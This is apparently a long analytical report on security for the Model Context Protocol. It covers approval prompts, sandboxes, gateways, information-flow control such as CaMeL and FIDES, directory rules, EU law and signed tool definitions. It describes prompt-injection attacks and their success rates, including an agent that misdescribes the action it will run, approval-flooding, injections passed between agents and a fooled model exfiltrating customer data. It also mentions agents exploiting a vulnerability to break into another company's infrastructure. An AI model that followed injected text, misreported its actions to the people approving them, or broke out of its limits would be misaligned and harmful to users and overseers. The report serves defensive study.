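| The user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

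The second row roughly matches MCP's recommendation that clients show tool inputs. This helps, but a record number means little to somebody who doesn't know which customer it belongs to or how the model chose it. The later rows add that information. In one of the study's examples, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

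The adjusted gain from reorganising the facts in the last row was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Hossain and colleagues also tested people under conditions that made it unusually easy to pay attention. Their volunteers had nothing else to do and every other request was unsafe, which may be why even the plainest prompt did better than the prompts in Anthropic's experiment. A support worker who sees one bad deletion in a thousand would probably read less carefully, and might not accept prompts that take twice as long.

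Anthropic's data suggest that agents should ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is loose because people may reject a plan they dislike even if it isn't dangerous. Still, a staff member might check one list of 12 proposed deletions more carefully than 12 separate prompts.

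### Is the approved action the one that runs?

A person can read an approval request carefully and still approve a different action from the one that runs. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a coding agent itself writes the summary that the person approves. If an attacker has taken control of the agent through a prompt injection, the agent can describe a harmless action and run a different one.

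The remedy is for the host's own code to build the approval prompt from the actual call. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this with 15 language models as the approvers. In one case, the agent described an email to the user's boss but left out a blind copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the email based on the agent's description and refused it when they saw the call's real arguments. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from a prompt built from the actual call. With the second kind of prompt, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text. These results don't show how people would behave, but a person couldn't spot a recipient missing from the prompt either.

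Elicitation has the same weakness, except that the server writes the question. Kodathala and colleagues found that MCP's Python SDK passes the server's text to the client unchanged, including invisible characters. In their test, a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to another account produced identical questions, and both went through after the user accepted. A user who trusts the records server to delete the right record can reasonably trust its question too, but a question from an unfamiliar server is no more reliable than an annotation.

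The call can also change after the user approves it. Kodathala and colleagues examined how agent software pauses for approval and then resumes, and were able to test eight approval mechanisms for this problem. In four of them, something could alter the arguments between approval and execution, such as later code or whoever resumed the paused run. Two of the four were in Agno and Pydantic AI, which are also among the frameworks that ship with approval switched off. A developer who switches it on in either framework still has to make sure that the approved arguments are the ones that run. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a resumed run if its arguments differ from the approved ones.

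None of the seven mechanisms that could be tested for flooding limited the number of approval requests. In five of them, a single model turn produced 20 pending requests, so a compromised agent could easily wear down the person approving them.

In MCP's July revision, the client sends the arguments again with the user's answer to an elicitation, so a faulty client could collect an approval for record C-2291 and then name a different record. The revision recommends (SHOULD) that servers store a digest of the important arguments in `requestState`, along with the user's identity and a short expiry time, and reject a repeated call that doesn't match. These measures don't prevent a client from using the same approval twice, so a server that needs single-use approvals has to enforce that separately.

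Even when the arguments match, an approved call can have a different effect if something changes before it runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. For example, a staff member might approve the deletion of C-2291 as an empty duplicate just before a colleague moves the customer's live account into it. The arguments and the digest would still match. To catch this, the records server could include the time of the record's last change in `requestState` and request approval again if the record has changed since.

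## What can enforce security from outside the protocol?

If a staff member approves the wrong deletion, the record survives only if another system blocks the deletion. Such controls work outside MCP, so they don't depend on the model's judgment or on anyone reading a prompt. The company can install some of them itself, and others are conditions that a directory operator, a large customer or a government imposes on developers.

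### Limiting what a program can reach

In a sandbox, the operating system limits the files, programs and network addresses that a program can use. MCP's security guidance recommends sandboxing local servers but does not require it. Once the company sets up a sandbox, the operating system applies the limits every time the server runs, even if the server is malicious.

Limits on outgoing connections are probably the most useful for the records server. If its machine can contact only the customer database and the assistant, an attempt to send a copy of record C-2291 elsewhere before deleting it would fail, though the host still couldn't see whether the server had tried. A similar rule on the assistant's machine would stop the client from fetching internal addresses other than those of approved servers. MCP's guidance also recommends this precaution but doesn't require it.

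These limits cover only machines that the company controls, so they can't affect what the address firm does with data it has received. They also have to leave some connections open, so a server that can change the database can still damage it, and an assistant that can reach an email service can still leak data by email. The boundary may also have flaws that a capable agent can find. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents exploited a vulnerability to break into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

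A credential with narrow permissions lets the system that holds the data enforce the limit. For example, the company could give the nightly job, which may archive duplicate records but never delete them, a database account without permission to delete. The database would then reject a deletion even if the model called `delete_record` and the MCP server's access controls were faulty.

However, a staff member who removes duplicates needs permission to delete, and the database can't distinguish a duplicate from a live account with a similar name. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives a much narrower permission from the user's own request. It can limit the purpose, the resource, the arguments, the budget and the expiry time, and no text from a tool or the model can widen it. If the staff member asked to delete C-2291, a call to delete C-2292 would fail. Such a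 system can limit the permission less tightly when the request is to "clear up the duplicates", because that leaves the choice of records to the model.

### Gateways and policy engines

A gateway is a program that MCP messages pass through on their way to a server. An administrator can set it to refuse every call to `delete_record`, whichever of the company's applications sends it. The gateway can rely on a request's headers to identify the tool, because servers now reject requests whose headers and body name different tools. MCP recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls, and the gateway guarantees that the administrator can do so by refusing calls to chosen tools in advance.

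A gateway works only if calls can't go around it. The company needs a network rule that makes the records server accept connections only from the gateway. Local servers need other controls, because STDIO messages never cross the network. A gateway that filters by tool name also can't allow reading while blocking deleting if a server offers both through one general tool called `api_request`.

A policy engine can make finer distinctions, because it examines the arguments, the user and other facts before each call. The company can use one to define and enforce the "sensitive operations" that MCP leaves undefined. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel. If nothing untrusted has influenced the conversation, the engine allows the message. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may already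 read the content. If some may not, it asks the user and lists those members.

Somebody has to write such a policy for each tool, and the engine will enforce a mistaken policy as reliably as a good one. Still, the approach limits attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against automated prompt injections that adapt to each defence. Against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, the attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases with no defence and 7.7% with Progent, which restricts the agent to calls that fit the user's request. Progent reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points. PIGuard, a classifier that filters suspicious text, had stopped every fixed attack in the standard benchmark, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones got past it.

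### Planning before reading

Some designs use information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts its use accordingly. Within limits, it can guarantee that text from outside never grants permission and that private data doesn't reach the wrong people.

One of the best-known designs is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It uses two models. The first reads the user's request, but not the data that tools return, and writes a short program. If a staff member asks the assistant to send a manager a summary of the complaints in record C-2291, the program might be:

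```python
record = search_records(record_id="C-2291")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the complaints", record)
send_email(to="manager@example.com", body=summary)
```

The second, quarantined model reads the record but can't call any tools. An injection in the notes can distort the summary but can't add a call to `delete_record`, because the first model has already written the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the software that runs the program also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every call, it runs policy functions that check those tags and return "allow" or "deny". If the program had taken the email address from the record, a policy could stop the program from sending the summary to an address that a customer had typed in.

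Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four specialists. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve. Part of the difficulty is that the first model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any. Every tool in the study needed an added description of its output format, and many MCP servers would need the same because output schemas are optional. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

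CaMeL can also fail when one protected agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both followed their programs. But the coordinator pasted the applicants' details, including the hidden instruction, into a written request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the details to an outsider.

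Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, passes data to the next agent separately from instructions. On a benchmark of fixed attacks, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced completed work on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points. The attack success rate for GPT-5.5 was 0.0% even with no protection, so these attacks may be too weak to show how much the defences help the best models.

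With MCP, both designs have a more basic gap because they trust tool descriptions when the first model plans. If the definition of `check_address` contains a false rule about when to delete records, that rule can affect the program the model writes, so the company still has to review definitions and check their hashes. Outside text can also determine which of the program's existing steps run. For example, a program that deletes any record whose notes include the word "duplicate" would let customers decide what to delete.

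### A rule the model can't override

FIDES, a Microsoft system, gives the model more freedom. By default it hides untrusted text from the main model, but developers can let the model read that text and choose its own tool calls. The surrounding software labels what the model reads and checks the labels before each call. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework.

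Suppose the company adopts a rule of this kind: once the assistant has read an outside message, nothing from `search_records` may leave the company's network. The host records which sources the model has read during the session and runs this simplified check before each call:

```python
def check(server, sources_read):
    if server.run_by_company:
        return "allow"
    if "customer_records" not in sources_read:
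        return "allow"
    if "outside_message" in sources_read:
        return "block"
    return "ask the user"
```

A staff member now asks the assistant to deal with a new email, which contains an injection. The model is completely fooled:

| What the model tries to do | Sources read before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the email | None | Allowed |
| Search for other customers' details, as the injection instructs | Outside message | Allowed, because the company runs the records server |
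| Send the details to the attacker with `send_email` | Outside message, customer records | Blocked |
| Put the details into a call to `check_address` | Outside message, customer records | Blocked |
| Add a task to the company's own calendar | Outside message, customer records | Allowed |

The result would be the same if the model had first translated or encoded the details, because the check depends on what the model has read, not on what it writes. Searching the outgoing text would be less reliable. Li and colleagues include such a search in their system and acknowledge that it misses paraphrases and translations.

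The rule covers only the exits the company has identified. If the calendar server emails invitations to outsiders, the company should count it as an exit too. A link in the assistant's answer can also carry data out when the host displays it, so Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. Preventing the injection from causing a deletion requires a separate rule.

### Why do labels spread?

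The same check would often block legitimate work. If a customer emails to ask which address the company has on file, the assistant can look it up but can't reply. It also can't open the next email, because the request to fetch it goes to another firm's server and could carry customer data. A stricter version would treat the notes field as an outside message because customers write it, so almost any search could block outgoing calls for the rest of the session.

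Researchers call this label creep. Gregory and colleagues studied it by simulating over 9,000 tasks on groups of agents connected in different ways, without running a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had been exposed to it. In tasks with 20 calls, four of them sensitive, that share was about five percentage points higher when everything went through one coordinator than in the best possible layout. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread. Adding agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

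No layout eliminated the problem, partly because the simulation has no way to remove a label. The result still suggests that a company needs some safe way to remove one, such as having a person approve the reply to the customer.

Li and colleagues report a much smaller drop in completed tasks with PACE, at most three percentage points across eight benchmarks. However, the version they tested can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked, and their full formal guarantee covers only a stricter version.

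All these systems depend on somebody assigning the right labels. Microsoft suggests that some labels could come from existing annotations, by treating results from open-world tools as untrusted. But `search_records` has `openWorldHint: false`, so an injection in a customer's notes wouldn't be labeled untrusted. FIDES treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, so if the developer forgets to label `search_records`, a rule against leaking private data will never block its results. Microsoft acknowledges that a stricter default is possible and has asked developers whether they want one.

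MCP messages can already carry the labels in their `_meta` field. GitHub's MCP server can attach them, and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, has experimental support for reading them, but so far only from GitHub's server. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't provide them. The company using the gateway would have to supply an output schema, a function that assigns labels, and a policy for each tool.

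### What do the directories require?

The company can use these controls on its own systems, but it can't install them at the address firm. The operator of a popular directory has some leverage there, because developers want to reach its users. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a directory through which people can add MCP servers to Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic's directory policy and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set these main conditions:

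| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | A title, and `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint` where applicable | An explicit true or false for `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` |
| Descriptions | Must match the tool's behaviour, with no hidden instructions or interference with other tools | Must match the tool's behaviour, without concealing anything or steering the model's choice of plugin |
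| Login | OAuth 2.0, if a remote server requires authentication | A transparent process with only the necessary permissions, if the server requires authentication |
| Publisher | Verified contact details | Verified individual or business identity |

MCP makes annotations optional, but the directories require them. Anthropic reports that missing annotations account for 30% of rejections. Both companies also prohibit the kind of catch-all tool that defeats a gateway. OpenAI's definition of `destructiveHint` is broader than MCP's because it covers irreversible sends as well as deletions. Developers must therefore mark an email tool in its directory as destructive, which MCP's own definition doesn't require. The directories' login rules are weaker because, like MCP's, they apply only if the server's developer has decided to require a login.

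The checks vary in depth. Anthropic scans each new connector automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label. Reviewers later choose some especially useful connectors, test every tool in them, and label them "Verified", but Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit".

Claude uses the annotations to decide when to ask for approval. Tools marked destructive always trigger a prompt, while tools marked read-only can run without one. A false `readOnlyHint` in a Community connector could therefore remove a prompt when the only prior check was an automated scan, which provides little evidence that the hint is true. The developer risks removal for a false declaration, which is some reason to believe the hint.

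OpenAI keeps checking tool definitions after publication, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. If the address firm added an instruction to `check_address` in June, ChatGPT would keep using the March definition until the new one passed automated checks. The firm also couldn't move its server to a different domain without submitting a new plugin. But it could change the server's code or the results the server returns at any time without review.

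OpenAI rejects plugins over annotations. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a rejection made because the hints did not appear to match the tools' behaviour. In its guidelines, OpenAI no longer asks developers to justify each hint, although its review requirements still mention these justifications.

Li and colleagues explain why a review before publication can't always replace a check at each call. Two mail tools could have identical code that sends whatever text the model supplies, but the first could have instructions to fill in a fixed template and the second to copy a password out of the conversation. A reviewer who checks only the code and interface can't tell them apart. A reviewer who also reads the instructions might, unless the attacker has disguised them.

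OpenAI and Anthropic can remove a server at any time and for any reason, which protects future users but doesn't help customers whose data has already leaked. OpenAI reviews users' reports, and developers can appeal its decisions. Anthropic requires developers to investigate reports of vulnerabilities and may test listed software itself, but its terms do not oblige it to monitor what it lists.

### What does the official registry check?

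The official MCP registry is much less selective. It is meant to supply data to marketplaces, not directly to hosts. It does check that publishers control the GitHub account or web domain in their server's name, which Anthropic's directory doesn't require. It leaves code scanning to marketplaces and to the package registries that store the software.

Under the MCP Registry's moderation policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They don't remove servers with security vulnerabilities, and they advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Anyone can report a malicious server by opening an issue on GitHub. A removed server's entry usually remains available with the status "deleted", so each marketplace has to check for this status and remove the server from its own list.

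A listing is therefore reasonable evidence of who published a server, but weak evidence that the server is safe.

### What does the law require?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding law that can apply to MCP software. *Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the Act covers hardware and software on the EU market that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network. The Act very probably covers a desktop host sold in the EU. It probably doesn't cover the records server, because the company built that server for its own use. An online service such as the address firm's is harder to classify.

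Only part of the Act applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem (TechInformed). The duty also covers products that were already on the market (Jones Day, 2026). If attackers were using an exposed settings page like those OX Security found, the application's manufacturer would probably have to report it. A missing approval prompt that nobody had exploited wouldn't trigger this duty.

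Most of the other obligations apply from 11 December 2027. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists secure-by-design principles among the Act's main objectives and says manufacturers are responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. Under these rules, a manufacturer whose settings page let strangers run commands might find it harder to defend itself by saying that the SDK was behaving as expected. According to TechTarget, penalties can include fines, recalls and bans from the market, and open-source software stewards also have reporting duties. The foundation that looks after MCP might count as a steward.

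The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, with 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts on questions such as remote data processing and open-source software. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to consult it. Many developers may not know the Act exists. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), by the security vendor Greenbone, cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with it.

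Guidance from government agencies has less force than law. The US National Security Agency's report on MCP is advice, and private companies can generally adopt or ignore the security frameworks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. This guidance becomes binding when a law, a regulator or a contract requires compliance.

A large buyer could write a contract that requires the address firm to announce changes to its tool definitions, keep logs, submit to audits and pay damages for a leak. Audits are especially useful for checking what the protocol's messages don't show, such as how carefully the firm handles the data it receives. A small customer would probably have to accept the firm's standard terms.

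### How far do these rules reach?

Directories and large buyers can enforce security rules on only some servers. OpenAI directs developers of private servers to a custom connection, which doesn't go through the directory's review, and Claude also accepts custom connectors. The directory's rules don't apply to a server that a staff member adds this way. A buyer's contract binds only its own suppliers, and a free server that a hobbyist shares online may not be subject to any of these rules.

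But shared defaults spread much further. Annotations are part of a server's tool definitions, so a developer who adds them to satisfy Anthropic will normally send them to every other client too. A company that supplies tools to many agents can have a similar effect. StackOne, for example, announced in July 2026 that it now generates annotations automatically for every tool it exposes. Frameworks could do even more, because none of the 16 in the November study of approval had an approval step by default. Adding one to a few popular frameworks would protect applications whose developers have never read a directory's policy.

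The reply is right that safe defaults can spread widely, but unsafe ones spread just as easily, as the faulty P3P policy on Microsoft's support site did. A safe default also helps only where other software acts on it, and almost all the hosts in the November study ignored `destructiveHint`. Developers can usually switch off a default without penalty, whereas a directory can at least remove their server.

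The options differ in whom they bind and what happens after a breach:

| Means | Who is bound | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or network rule | Programs on the company's machines | Operating system or firewall | The action fails |
| Narrow credential | Whoever uses it | The system that holds the data | Access denied |
| Gateway | Clients whose calls pass through it | The gateway | The call never reaches the server |
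| Policy engine or data-flow rule | The agent | Host or gateway, before each call | The call fails, or the user has to approve it |
| Anthropic or OpenAI directory | Developers who want a listing | The directory's operator, often by automated scan | Rejection or removal |
| Official MCP registry | Publishers of listed servers | The registry for identity, others for code | Removal for malware, spam and similar abuses, but not for vulnerabilities |
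| Purchase contract | The supplier | The buyer or an auditor | Damages or lost business |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of covered products on the EU market | Market surveillance authorities | Fines, recalls or a market ban |
| Official guidance | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | Nobody by default | None by itself |
| Shared default | Developers and users who leave it on | Nobody by default | None for switching it off |

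## Could a revised protocol enforce more?

Directories and contracts bind only the developers who need them, whereas a change to MCP could apply to every client and server. Researchers have proposed several such changes, mostly signatures, certificates and new declarations. Each would help enforcement only if it let somebody check a fact they now have to take on trust.

### What does a signed tool definition prove?

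MCP servers send their tool definitions unsigned. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures. The address firm would sign the definition of `check_address` with a private key and publish the matching public key, which a client could use to confirm that the firm had signed exactly that text. The client could hide or block a tool whose signature was missing or wrong. Any change to the definition would need a new version number, a new signature and fresh approval from the user.

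Clients can already detect changes by keeping their own hashes, and HTTPS confirms which domain they are connected to. A signature adds the most when someone other than the firm has handled the definition. For example, an attacker who took over the firm's server could rewrite the definition, but couldn't sign it if the firm kept the private key on another machine. An impostor who copied the tool's name and description couldn't sign them as the firm either.

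Bhatt and colleagues call that kind of impersonation "tool poisoning". A signature doesn't stop the hidden instructions described earlier, since a dishonest firm can sign those too. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft that also proposes signed definitions, says that a signature identifies a tool's author but doesn't show that the tool is safe.

Like a stored hash, a signature reveals little about later changes to the code. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents for financial information, but its provider does not change the version number. They suggest including a hash of the interface specification for the service behind the tool. That would detect a change in the requests the service accepts, but a tool can start uploading files without that kind of change.

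The signature in Sharif's design covers the tool's name, description and input schema, and optionally the author's web address. It leaves out the annotations, so a server could change `readOnlyHint` from false to true without invalidating the signature, and a host that relied on the hint would stop asking for approval. Sharif could fix this by adding one field. A bigger problem is that the August 2026 version of the design still negotiates signatures during MCP's opening handshake, which the July revision of MCP removed.

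### What would AttestMCP add?

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) identify three weaknesses in MCP's original design. Servers declare their own capabilities, and nobody confirms them. A server can use sampling to send text to the host's model as if the user had written it. Text from one server can also influence calls to another. They propose an extension, AttestMCP, that includes a component for each weakness.

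An authority would issue every server with a capability certificate. Simplified, the one for the records server might look like this:

```json
{
  "server_id": "records-server",
  "capabilities": ["tools"],
  "issued_by": "example-authority",
  "expires_at": 1798761600,
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The client could check the authority's signature and refuse a server that used a feature missing from its certificate. But the capabilities listed in the certificate are broad MCP features, so a certificate that allows a server to offer tools would allow tools that delete records as well as tools that search them.

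Each message would also carry a code computed from its content and a secret key, along with a timestamp and a random value. The client would reject a message if somebody had altered it, if it was more than 30 seconds old, or if its random value had appeared before. Both sides need the same key, so the code can't prove to an auditor which of them wrote a message. Sharif's design could prove this because it signs messages with private keys.

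The other parts of AttestMCP are a tag showing which server a sampling request came from and a rule that the user must approve any flow of data from one server to another.

### Did it work?

Maloyan and Namiot adapted 710 attack scenarios from two existing benchmarks and wrote 137 of their own, for a total of 847. They ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with five MCP servers. As a baseline, they gave the models the same tools through direct function calls, without MCP, and kept the attack text and network delays the same. Then they repeated the tests with AttestMCP:

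| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server attacking through another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling requests | No equivalent | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise the first two columns by writing that MCP amplifies attack success by 23–41%. These figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest increase, 16.6 points for instructions in retrieved content. The overall rates may not cover the same attacks, since the baseline has no sampling. All three models are now old, and the best current models resist published attacks far better, so the absolute rates probably don't apply to them.

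The 8.7% needs more explanation. In a separate test, Maloyan and Namiot compared three levels of isolation between servers:

| Data may pass between servers | Cross-server attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| If the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP is meant to ask the user by default before data passes between servers, but its reported attack success rate matches the setting where data never passes between them. If that setting was the one tested, a company that wanted the advertised protection would lose about a third of the tasks its assistant now completes. With the stated default, nearly a third of the attacks would still succeed, even if users reviewed each request carefully. Anthropic's paid testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands.

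AttestMCP's delay is too small to be a serious objection. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the client had stored the result of the certificate check, while a model typically takes between half a second and two seconds to respond.

### Do the weaknesses need a protocol fix?

Maloyan and Namiot's own experiment is evidence against their claim that better implementations alone can't fix these weaknesses, because they built AttestMCP as a shim, a layer of software added to the client. A client can identify the connection each message arrived on, so it can label text by server and block data from passing between servers without changing MCP. Systems such as FIDES already control data flows this way. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies message signing and replay protection in a gateway outside the protocol.

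Certificates, by contrast, need an authority to issue them and servers to present them. But Maloyan and Namiot don't report how much each part of AttestMCP contributed to the drop in successful attacks. They acknowledge that a certified server can still send malicious content, so it's hard to credit certificates with much of the drop in successful attacks through retrieved content. Telling the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%, with no new software.

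Their stronger argument is based on what developers do. None of the three hosts they examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) showed the user that a sampling request had come from a server. The hosts could have shown this, but the specification didn't require it. Requiring a label might lead more developers to add one, though a server still couldn't detect whether the host displayed it.

The July revision dealt more effectively with part of the sampling problem. Servers could previously question a client at any time, and the specification merely recommended that they do so only while handling one of the client's requests. Model Context Protocol (2026) made this mandatory. It also replaced the messages that servers used to ask these questions, so an unsolicited question is no longer a breach that somebody has to detect. Sampling itself is being phased out, although the Agentic AI Foundation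 describes a minimum of 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

### Could hardware vouch for the records?

If a customer's lawyer asks whether the assistant deleted record C-2291, the company can provide its logs, but it wrote those logs itself. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes a way to produce records that outsiders could check for themselves.

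It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't normally read or alter. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside. Anybody can check the signature against the chip maker's published keys.

An open-source gateway called cMCP runs its policy checks in such an environment. It allows, blocks or redacts each call and adds the decision to a signed record. The attestation includes a fingerprint of the policy. If the company had promised that its nightly job would never call `delete_record`, an auditor could confirm that the gateway was applying the promised policy and see its decision on each call. Ordinary logs don't give an auditor this assurance.

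Siddique acknowledges several limits. The attestation shows which policy ran, but not whether it was a good one. The record stops at the gateway, so it can show that a deletion went through but not what the records server did next. It also can't include calls that bypassed the gateway. cMCP was still a developer preview in July 2026, and by default it produces one signed claim per session, not one per call.

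The hardware is also vulnerable. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems using a device that costs less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a company has if it keeps the gateway in its own building. An outsider who distrusts the company would have more reason to believe the record if an independent cloud provider held the machine.

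The hardware also wouldn't prove that a person approved the deletion. The gateway could record that it received an approval, but any click by the staff member would happen on an ordinary computer outside the protected area.

### Could a host declare that it asks?

*When Neither Side Confirms* suggests a much simpler addition, a capability with which a host declares that it obtains human approval. MCP has no such capability now, but the assistant's client might send it like this:

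```json
"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
  "humanApproval": {}
}
```

The records server could then delete a record without asking the user again, and refuse only when neither it nor the host had asked. This would make failing closed less annoying for users. If every destructive tool refused to run without a person's answer, 79.4% of the study's host-tool pairs would end in a refusal. In 14.4% of all pairs, the server would refuse a call the user had already approved in the host, because it couldn't detect the approval. The declaration would prevent those refusals, but not the refusals in another 65% of pairs, where nobody would have asked the user.

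A general declaration could also be true of the host but false for a particular call. VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only, Crush approves calls automatically when it runs without a user present, and many hosts let users click "always allow". A separate field on each call would be more accurate.

The host would also fill in that field, though. Between honest parties, the declaration would prevent duplicate prompts and needless refusals, but the records server couldn't detect a false declaration. Many false declarations might not come from attackers. A developer could copy the setting from an example, or switch it on because users complained about refusals, much as website administrators copied faulty P3P policies to get past Internet Explorer. The declaration is therefore a good enough reason to skip a second prompt for a routine deletion, but not to abolish the 30-day recovery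 period.

### How do signed agent cards compare?

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for agents that pass work to one another. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, now at version 1.0, is meant for agents that might not reveal their internal workings. A client therefore learns about a remote agent from its agent card, which lists details including its address, login requirements and features. AG2's *Card Signing* warns that anyone who substituted a false card could redirect calls to another machine or remove a login requirement.

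A2A has a standard way to sign these cards, which MCP lacks for tool definitions, but signing is optional. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a blog post from the gateway vendor API7, agents may sign their cards and clients should verify any signature they find. In AG2's framework, developers have to switch on signing and verification separately. An attacker who substitutes a card can leave it unsigned, and a client that accepts unsigned cards won't detect the substitution.

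Clients also need their own list of acceptable key sources. A signature can include the web address of the key that verifies it, as a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation shows, so a forger could sign a card with their own key and link to that key, and the signature would check out. A2A's designers have standardised the signature format but left clients to decide which keys to trust, just as MCP's maintainers left them to decide which servers count as "trusted servers". Even a valid signature doesn't show that a card's claims, such as careful handling of customer data, are true.

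### What can a browser enforce?

WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent working in the user's browser. *WebMCP*, a draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, is not a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard or on the W3C standards track. Chrome was still offering the feature as a trial in September 2026.

The browser can enforce rules on a page because it runs the page and controls what the agent can reach. Suppose the company offers `search_records` on its support site, which also embeds another firm's page. By default, the embedded page can't register any tools (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The security guidance from Chrome for Developers adds that the embedded page can't see or use the company's tools unless the company has listed that page's address. The other firm can't evade these rules by writing its page differently, because the browser enforces them. The browser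 can also identify which site each tool came from without relying on a name the tool's author chose.

Browser developers can test these duties. Searchfox, a search tool for Firefox's source code, lists shared tests for WebMCP that cover the permission rules and the restriction to secure connections.

WebMCP, however, has much the same gap as MCP in enforcing user approval. A page can set `consequentialHint` on a tool whose action is important or irreversible, so that the browser or agent can ask the user first. This hint describes sending an email better than `destructiveHint` does, but a dishonest page can leave it out. The guidance says only that the browser or agent *can* ask, and as of September the designers were still discussing how to manage consent. Tool descriptions and results still reach the model as text, and *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a Microsoft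 presentation, lists both as routes for prompt injection.

An MCP host occupies a similar position between the server and the model, so its developer could adopt equivalent rules today. But no small group controls MCP hosts, since anyone can write one. By contrast, a few organisations make the major browsers, so if they agreed to require approval for certain actions, a handful of updates would protect most users.

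### Should more of the rules be mandatory?

Some possible new requirements would be much easier to check than others:

| Possible requirement | How somebody could check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers MUST sign tool definitions | Any client can verify the signature | Unsigned servers stop working |
| Servers MUST refuse a destructive call if the client can't relay a question and hasn't declared approval | Call the tool on test data from such a client | Many refusals with today's hosts |
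| Hosts MUST ask by default unless a tool is annotated as safe | Install the host and try an unannotated tool | More prompts |
| Hosts MUST declare approval only when a person has approved the call | Inspect the deployment | Audits |

The most immediate argument against mandatory signatures is that strict clients would reject nearly every existing server on the day the requirement took effect. AttestMCP therefore includes a permissive mode, which accepts unsigned servers with a warning, but Maloyan and Namiot concede that users would stay in that mode if most servers remained unsigned. Bhatt and colleagues list other burdens, including protecting the keys, asking users to approve changed tools again, and certifying that components carry out policy checks. A company can do this work more easily than someone who maintains a free server in their spare time.

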